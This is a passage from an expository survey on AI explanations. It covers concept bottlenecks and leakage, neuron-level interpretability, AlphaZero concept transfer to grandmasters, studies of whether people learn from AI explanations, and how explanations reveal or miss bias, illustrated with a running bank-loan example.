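A network may also have no clear direction for a concept that people care about. One solution is to train it to use that concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that first predict a list of named concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the networks rated ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then graded the arthritis. For photographs of birds, they predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, then chose among 200 species.

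A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade. She can also check whether the grade would have been lower without the spur, though this only tells her about the model, since removing a real spur from the knee might not improve the arthritis. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a version in which the concepts appear in a written caption. On the kinds of picture the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. But the experimenters picked that concept from a list for the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

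Naming the concepts doesn't explain how the second stage combines them. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out that this stage often remains a black box, or loses accuracy when designers simplify it. They replaced it with a set of small decision trees that show which combinations of concepts matter.

A worse problem is that the value of a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose the bank trains a network whose first stage predicts whether an applicant has a steady job, as a number from 0 to 1. The second stage calculates

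score = 10 × steady job − 8

and the bank lends if the score is at least 0. Two applicants both have steady jobs. The first owns her home and gets 0.9, for a score of 1. The second rents and gets 0.7, for a score of −1. Home ownership isn't on the list of concepts, but the first stage has learned to pass it on through the size of the number. The bank's letter tells both applicants "steady job: yes", and the second can't find out that renting cost him the loan.

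A loan officer who corrects both values to 1 will approve both applicants. If renters do default more often, the correction, though true, makes the system's predictions worse.

Leakage is most likely when the two stages are trained together, because training can then adjust the first stage's concepts to improve the second stage's predictions. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, models trained this way misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for models whose stages were trained separately and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost with the bottleneck. Leakage could explain some of that gain, but the error rates alone aren't enough to tell.

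Checking the concepts for accuracy wouldn't reveal leaked information either. The jointly trained models got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong and the separately trained ones 3.4%, but that test rounds each value to yes or no, which discards the differences that would carry leaked information. A designer can reduce the risk of leakage by training the second stage on people's yes-or-no labels, which contain no such differences, but this method was less accurate on the birds.

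### Do networks have concepts we can name?

Most networks have no bottleneck, and researchers disagree about whether their internal parts have meanings that people can name. The natural parts to examine are neurons, the units that each produce one activation, but early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

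The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers responded with *sparse autoencoders*, separate models that learn to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few items from a long list of "features". Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) reports that artificially activating such a feature changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways.

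These features may not be *the* concepts of the network, for three reasons. The researchers choose how many features to look for, and Anthropic found that a larger number gives a finer picture of the model. A concept may also need more than one direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026) describes a vision model in which "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Finally, the names primarily describe parts of the second model, which only approximates the network.

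The second model may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

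However, a neuron can have one job without having one name that describes it. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the neuron, but a user told that an "iy" neuron had affected an answer about shelving would be baffled. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on whether weak activations are included.

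A neuron's name can also describe what activates it but miss what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines both. One neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

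A good name should let someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave another AI model written descriptions of neurons. The model could then tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, and the judge was a model rather than a person. But texts written using the descriptions also activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A label that was merely plausible would be unlikely to produce such texts. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

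Given these results, the pessimism of 2023 seems overdone, at least for the strong activations of open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether these results apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs.

Even a complete set of names might not be a usable explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read 286,000 names to understand one word of an answer. A shorter list might be enough for a narrower question, such as why the model wrote one name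 rather than another in its answer.

### Teaching concepts that have no name

Networks can also have concepts that people don't have yet. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

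They couldn't start from examples of a concept, as Kim and colleagues do, because nobody knew which concepts to look for. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so each position gave them a line of play that it preferred and others that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

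v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Among the directions that fit, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours simple directions with many zeros. For plans that work by *preventing* something, they reversed the inequality.

Most directions found this way were useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, and removed 27.1% of those left.

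Four grandmasters then took part. The 2023 version of the paper names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each stage usually had four puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

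| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the changes vary so much between concepts that the standard error should be at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than chance, but it is less certain than reported.

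The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned that the natural-looking move in this test is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this strong are less prone to it. The experiment with the grandmasters had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did have such a control, and training on random positions helped much less than training on the concept. With only four participants, the grandmaster experiment is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say.

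In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defences around Black's king, then brought the bishop to the same square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

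Schut and colleagues can describe this concept only roughly, as using tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. To define the concept more precisely, they mapped how its direction relates to those for concepts players already have, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

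## Learning: what the user can do afterwards without the system

The grandmasters solved their final puzzles without AlphaZero's help, so their results showed what they could do on their own. Any test of learning has to remove the system's help in this way.

### The test with the AI removed

Suppose the bank hires a loan officer and tests her on old files whose outcomes it knows. From the files alone, she correctly judges whether the borrower repaid in 60 of 100 cases. With the system's advice, she gets 80 right. After a year of working with the system, she judges 100 new files without it and again gets 60 right. The advice made her more accurate while she had it, but she did not learn to predict repayment better on her own.

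An officer may still have learned a lot about the system. If she has memorised its formula, she can predict its score for any applicant, but she will also take off half a point when an applicant has moved recently, which has no bearing on who repays.

Evidence of learning is stronger when people are tested without the system on new cases that call for the same skill, preferably after a delay. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had worked with an AI assistant answered follow-up questions without it. They kept some of their advantage, and the researchers found no sign of harm. The researchers called this "carry over" rather than learning, because the questions concerned the task people had just done and came immediately afterwards. Most experiments on explanations use new cases, but few include a delay.

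Unaided performance can also get worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy at several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the drop is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that AI caused a loss of skill.

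### Giving the explanation without the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), people saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one nutrition fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. People answered three questions about each fact, with different meals each time. They answered the first and third without help, and the second with whatever help the researchers were testing. A simulated "Meal Assistant" gave the advice and was always right, although the researchers told people only that it was right most of the time.

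Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

The gain is the rise in someone's score divided by the gap between their first score and a perfect score, so going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.2. If the score falls, the loss is divided by the first score instead. The table shows average gains from three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people. The last column shows the same people's gains on other facts, for which they had no AI help and saw only whether their answers were correct.

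| What people saw | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation with an explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, but after giving their own answer | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| An explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time. But only those who saw an explanation without a recommendation clearly learned more than they did without AI help, probably because a recommendation lets people skip the explanation. If the assistant says only that avocados are a significant source of fat, people have to find the avocado and work out which meal to choose.

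The comparison between designs is indirect because each row is a separate experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid online workers, which could have affected the results, but a replication of the third with only volunteers reached the same conclusions.

The second row is more surprising, because committing to an answer first might make people think harder about the explanation. In another condition, which had no AI, people gave their answer, then found out whether it was correct and read the same kind of explanation. Their later gains were between 0.320 and 0.354 in all three experiments. So people learned from an explanation that came with feedback on their answer, but not from one that came with the assistant's advice. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback more carefully than optional advice, or pay more attention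 to human experts than to an AI.

These people did no worse without the recommendation, but they had only two meals to choose from, so a fact about avocados was almost enough to work out the answer. A doctor choosing among ten treatments might do worse without a recommendation.

### Explaining why the user's own choice is worse

People can also learn when the system does give its answer, if the explanation addresses the mistake they were likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A *contrastive* explanation compares two answers to the same case, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the case to get a different answer.

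People chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation started with the exercise many people would choose for her, resistance training, and compared the two: resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. To predict the likely mistake, the researchers had trained a second model on choices that laypeople made without help.

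The analysis covered 628 people, who did five tasks alone, then fourteen with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The scores below are for the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Help in the middle fourteen tasks | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
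| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

The contrast with the predicted mistake beat the ordinary explanation by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. It did not clearly beat a contrast with a random exercise, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. The advantage over no help is less certain than it looks, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help. This doesn't affect the comparisons between kinds of explanation.

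Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a predicted mistake improved people's skills afterwards, but didn't help them resist bad advice during the experiment. The AI was wrong on four of the fourteen tasks, and people followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with both these explanations and ordinary ones. On those four tasks, the contrast was between two wrong answers, and the AI's was the more tempting one.

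An explanation may also leave out what a learner needs because the system doesn't need it. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) had 60 non-expert chess players practise endgames over three days. Each day they played three games alone, three with any help their group was given, and three alone again, and no position appeared twice. One group got no help and another saw the best move highlighted. A third group also read a reason taken from the factors that the chess engine Stockfish uses to score positions, such as how exposed the king is. The reasons given to a fourth group also covered things those factors don't represent explicitly, including whether a move leads to checkmate.

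Only the fourth group played significantly better alone than the group without help. It also won more than the group that saw highlighted moves, though its moves were not rated significantly better. The reasons drawn from the engine's factors alone produced no clear benefit. With about 15 players per group, the study could have been too small to detect a benefit, and the third and fourth groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Still, a beginner needs to hear about checkmate even if the engine can choose good moves without a separate term for it. Clancey had the same difficulty when he tried to teach medicine from MYCIN's rules.

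### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose the bank's system explains every score to the loan officer, and she reads hundreds of times that a recent move lowered an applicant's score. The explanations are faithful, because the formula does lower scores for recent moves. But if she concludes that people who have just moved are bad borrowers, she has learned something false about lending, and she will still believe it if she goes to work at a bank with a better formula.

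*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found that explanations can have lasting effects of this kind. In its first study, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with borrowers described by ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay. Investors doubled their money if the borrower had repaid and lost it otherwise. Everyone made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI's predictions, then decided again about the first ten borrowers without help. In half of the design, some people saw only the predictions, while others also saw LIME's estimate of how much each trait had contributed to each prediction.

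| Share of decisions that paid best | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, and their decisions stayed worse after the AI was gone. Many people already thought that very competitive borrowers were less likely to repay. LIME showed that the model also counted competitiveness against borrowers, and people then gave competitiveness too much weight. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction.

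They were less willing to learn that they were wrong. At the start they relied most on how agreeable a borrower was, which had little effect on the model's predictions. They gave this trait less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then relied on it as heavily as before once the explanations were gone.

A second study, with 153 property experts, measured these changes in belief more directly. The experts estimated how much features such as a balcony or the local share of Green voters affected apartment prices in Frankfurt and Cologne. Those who saw SHAP values moved their estimates about a quarter of the way towards those values. That fraction was about 50% larger when the expert's estimate and the SHAP value matched on whether a feature raised or lowered the price. Experts who saw only the AI's predictions hardly changed their estimates.

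The experts then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. According to the explanations some of them had seen, the difference between a high and a low share of Green voters was worth about €1,265 per square metre in Frankfurt and Cologne. In Chemnitz, these experts priced apartments in areas with many Green voters €2,952 higher on average than those in areas with few. The difference was €479 among experts who had never had help.

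Each expert priced only one apartment in Chemnitz, so these averages are rough, and Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. The result therefore shows that people apply what they learn from an explanation in places the model doesn't cover. It doesn't show that doing so caused harm in Chemnitz, whereas the investment game did show lasting harm.

### Finding out what happened

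Participants in the investment game did not find out during the task whether borrowers had repaid. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most research on people working with AI has this gap. They checked whether each of the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer.

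Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the right answer after they had decided. None of the 10 compared giving this feedback with withholding it, and only three examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. Their tasks also varied widely and included screening baggage, predicting basketball games, sorting recycling and translating computer code.

Berger and colleagues then compared studies by how well people working with an AI performed relative to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below that baseline. When people had both, the score was 0.30 standard deviations above it, although the margin of error included zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

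The pattern is promising, but the results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, so their tasks could account for the difference. The measure also covers performance with the AI present. People who got feedback may have learned when to trust the AI, which is part of understanding the system, without getting better at the task itself.

Seeing who repaid would help the loan officer correct her belief about people who have recently moved, but she has to wait years to find out. If she refuses everyone who has just moved, she never learns whether they would have repaid.

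### Answers and explanations from language models

A chatbot can give a student the answer, explain it or offer a hint. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part, with four 90-minute sessions on the material (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had instructions designed to protect learning, and gave hints instead of answers.

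*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students' practice results improved by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the tutor. When they later worked without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than students who had never had one. The tutor largely avoided this harm, according to *Verification Learning Theory* (2026). So the 127% improvement in practice did little more than keep the tutor's students from falling behind.

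*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with answers more directly, in a preregistered experiment that varied the help 1,200 people received with practice problems. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, gives the results for people who saw the answer before trying the problem. Whether they saw only answers, standard explanations or customised explanations, they scored 85–90% in practice. On the later test, the answer-only group scored 50–52%, the standard-explanation group 50–55% and the customised-explanation group 55–60%. Practice scores therefore did not show which group was learning more. People learned most from explanations when they had tried the problem first.

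In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues included explanations with arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing the right answer alone. A flawed solution can still show which method to use, and a student can correct the arithmetic. The loan officer is worse off because her system's mistake is in the rule itself.

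*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library, some of them with AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those without it, and didn't finish significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that engineers who engaged with the material while using the AI tended to preserve their learning, while those who delegated the work to it tended to learn less.

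Two other studies found a similar split outside programming. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations of concepts. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they lost access to it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. After losing access to AI, people did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it, particularly if they had used it to get direct answers.

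In these last three cases, people decided what to ask. Someone who asks for an explanation may be keener to learn, and might have done well with any kind of help. The mathematics experiments by Bastani and Kumar are better evidence because the researchers chose which kind of help each person got.

### The effort of learning

Explanations that teach usually require some effort from the user, and not everyone wants to make it. Gajos and Mamykina asked people how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the assistant gave only an explanation, those who enjoy it more had a later learning gain of 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the rest. The two groups learned about equally well from feedback with an explanation. People who are less inclined to think hard may therefore benefit least from a design that relies on their willingness to do so.

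This trait doesn't always matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications with different forms of explanation. Those who enjoy demanding thought were no more accurate than the others. People found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, yet made more accurate decisions with them. Cau and Spano didn't test what people could do afterwards without the AI, but their result on counterfactuals is another reason not to choose explanations by how clear users find them.

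People also dislike having an AI correct them. In the exercise experiment, those who had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than those who saw a contrast before choosing, though they learned about as much. Across everyone who had AI help, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned, and those who enjoyed the task more learned very slightly less. A company that chooses explanations based on customer satisfaction could therefore easily end up with ones that teach nothing.

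How much effort a system should ask of users depends on what they will have to do later. A trainee loan officer who will have to catch the system's mistakes has good reason to work through some files before seeing its advice. Buçinca and colleagues note that teachers can often slow students down in ways that would be unacceptable in real decisions, and a doctor in an emergency shouldn't have to complete an exercise to get a recommendation. Their own design suggests that people can learn without much extra effort. Participants who saw a contrast with their likely mistake learned the most, but didn't rate the task as more mentally demanding than the other participants did.

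## Bias verification: checking what the system relies on

A loan officer who judges files well on her own may still not notice that the bank's system treats one group of applicants worse than another. Each refusal can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Other kinds of bias can be visible in the explanation of a single decision. So whether an explanation helps depends on which kind of bias the checker is looking for, and the word "bias" has at least four meanings.

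A system may use a *protected trait*, such as ethnicity or gender, as an input, or it may use a *proxy*, an input that correlates with a protected trait. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of zip code for race, length of credit history for age, and university for gender. A system may also rely on an *accidental cue*, which happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a label that one hospital puts on its X-rays. Whichever inputs it uses, it may produce *unequal outcomes*, such as approving one group's loans more often than another's.

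| Kind of bias | What an explanation of one output can reveal | What the checker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a protected trait | That the trait affected this output | The same check on other cases, where the trait may matter more |
| Use of a proxy | That the input affected this output | Figures on how the input differs between groups |
| Reliance on an accidental cue | That the cue affected this output, if the cue is present | Enough knowledge of the subject to see that the cue is irrelevant |
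| Unequal outcomes | Nothing | Outcomes for many people in each group |

The entries in the middle column depend on the explanation being faithful. A company can produce explanations that conceal a model's reliance on a protected trait, as Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl point out in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022).

A system can have one of these biases without the others. Suppose a short stay at an address signals trouble among people who grew up nearby but not among recent immigrants, who have all moved recently. A formula without immigration status has to penalise both groups for a short stay. Including that protected trait would make outcomes fairer, because the formula could then ignore short stays for immigrants. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which including such traits left disadvantaged groups better off, and note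 that excluding the traits is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair decisions.

### A gap that no single explanation contains

Suppose the bank's applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. Ethnicity is not an input to the formula. The groups have the same average income and debt, but group A averages 0.5 on years at address and group B averages −0.5, because many families in group B arrived recently. Their average scores are

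group A: 2 × 0 − 3 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

group B: 2 × 0 − 3 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

The groups' scores therefore differ by 1 on average. Say the refused applicant and her neighbour both belong to group B. The attribution for the neighbour's score of −0.25 is +1 for income, −0.75 for debt and −0.5 for his address. It truthfully gives ethnicity no weight. A counterfactual explanation agrees, since changing his ethnicity and nothing else would leave his score the same. The bank could send out a thousand explanations like these, all of them true, without mentioning the gap between the groups. (Shapley values under the conditional definition could give ethnicity a share, but only if the bank recorded it.)

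To see how the gap affects approvals, suppose there are ten applicants in each group. Everyone in group A has 0.5 for years at address, and everyone in group B has −0.5. In each group, the scores from income and debt alone are −2.25, −2, −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 2 and 2.25. The five applicants in each group with positive scores would repay a loan, and the other five would not. The bank adds the address term to each score and approves everyone whose total is 0 or more.

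| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Repaid, out of those approved | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The neighbour is the one person in group B who would repay but doesn't get a loan.

Each row corresponds to a way of measuring fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) defines several. *Demographic parity* requires the groups to have equal rates in the first row, *equality of opportunity* in the second, and *equality of odds* in both the second and the third. In the first row, group B's approval rate is two-thirds of group A's. According to Goyal and colleagues, US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

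The last row could mislead the bank. Borrowers from group B repay more reliably because the bank demanded more of them. If the bank looks only at its existing customers, it will see the better repayment and may conclude that it has nothing to worry about.

In this example, dropping the address term would make the groups equal on every row, which is unusual. If the groups also differed in how often they would repay, the bank generally couldn't satisfy all the measures at once. Someone would have to decide which measure matters, and they couldn't get the answer from an explanation of the formula.

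Once someone has found a gap, though, it is possible to explain the gap itself. Daish and colleagues propose shuffling the values of one input among all the people and measuring how much of the gap disappears:

importance of input j = S − (1/K) × Σ Sₖⱼ

Here S is the gap between the groups, Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th shuffle of input j, and the sum runs over K shuffles. The method was designed for gaps in measures like those in the table, but this example uses the gap in average score, which is easier to work with. The bank's gap is 1. If it shuffles years at address, both groups average 0 on that input, the gap falls to about 0, and the importance of the address is 1 − 0 = 1. Shuffling debts leaves the gap at about 1, so the importance of debt is 0. This explanation connects the address with ethnicity, which the individual attributions couldn't do.

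The calculation requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and a lender may not have that information. The real loan records that Goyal and colleagues used to study gender bias didn't include gender, because US lenders aren't allowed to consider it in their decisions, so the researchers had to add it artificially. A rule that keeps a trait out of the decision can also remove the data needed to check for bias.

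### Cues that nobody suspected

The best-known success of explanations in this area is the discovery that a classifier was relying on an accidental cue, snow, to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin reported in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, that seeing this changed how much people trusted the classifier. The case was easy in one respect, because anyone who knows what a wolf is knows that snow isn't part of the animal.

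Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined a harder case. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. Similarly, a real model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the picture.

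The researchers needed models with known faults to test explanations, so they added a cue to all the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. The models judged bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, or the breed of a dog.

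If the checker knew about the tag and looked at a picture that contained it, feature attributions did highlight it. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across four methods, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps from a model that did not use the tag scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the checker knew to look for it.

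A checker who doesn't know about the tag will probably look at ordinary pictures, which don't contain it, so the explanations can't highlight it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of the participants about possible accidental cues. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

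| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations had some effect, since even people without a warning gave the faulty model a 3 instead of a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a 3. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had received the warning and saw the importance of named concepts. Kim and colleagues' method calculates that importance from examples the user supplies, so it can test for a hospital tag only after somebody has thought of that possibility.

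*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. However, it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a person looking at an explanation may miss traces of a cue that it contains. Hatherley and colleagues grant that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal accidental cues, but argue that they can still help doctors tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is a different task from finding out what a model relies on.

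### Noticing bias and correcting it

Even when an explanation shows that a system used an improper input, the reader still has to regard that input as improper. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied such judgements with 160 online workers in the US. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend and saw one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds described the whole model, using either its weights or reoffending rates in the training data. The other two concerned the particular defendant, using either similar past cases or changes that would have altered the prediction.

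The model used race as an input, but changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction in just 23 of about 1,000 test cases, all of them close calls. Dodge and colleagues made sure that two of each person's six cases were among these 23. Someone who picked six cases at random would have an 87% chance of seeing none of the 23, and could easily conclude that race made no difference.

People rated predictions that depended on race as less fair. This difference was larger when they saw explanations of the particular case than when they saw descriptions of the whole model. It seemed largest with counterfactual explanations, which stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But counterfactuals had this effect only on people who already thought that using race was unfair, and about a third of the participants considered it fair or were neutral. The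 counterfactual finding is less certain than the others because it became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these views.

People who judge a system to be unfair also don't necessarily make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a deliberately biased model. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model counted women's colleges against applicants. The explanations were bars showing how much each input contributed to the prediction.

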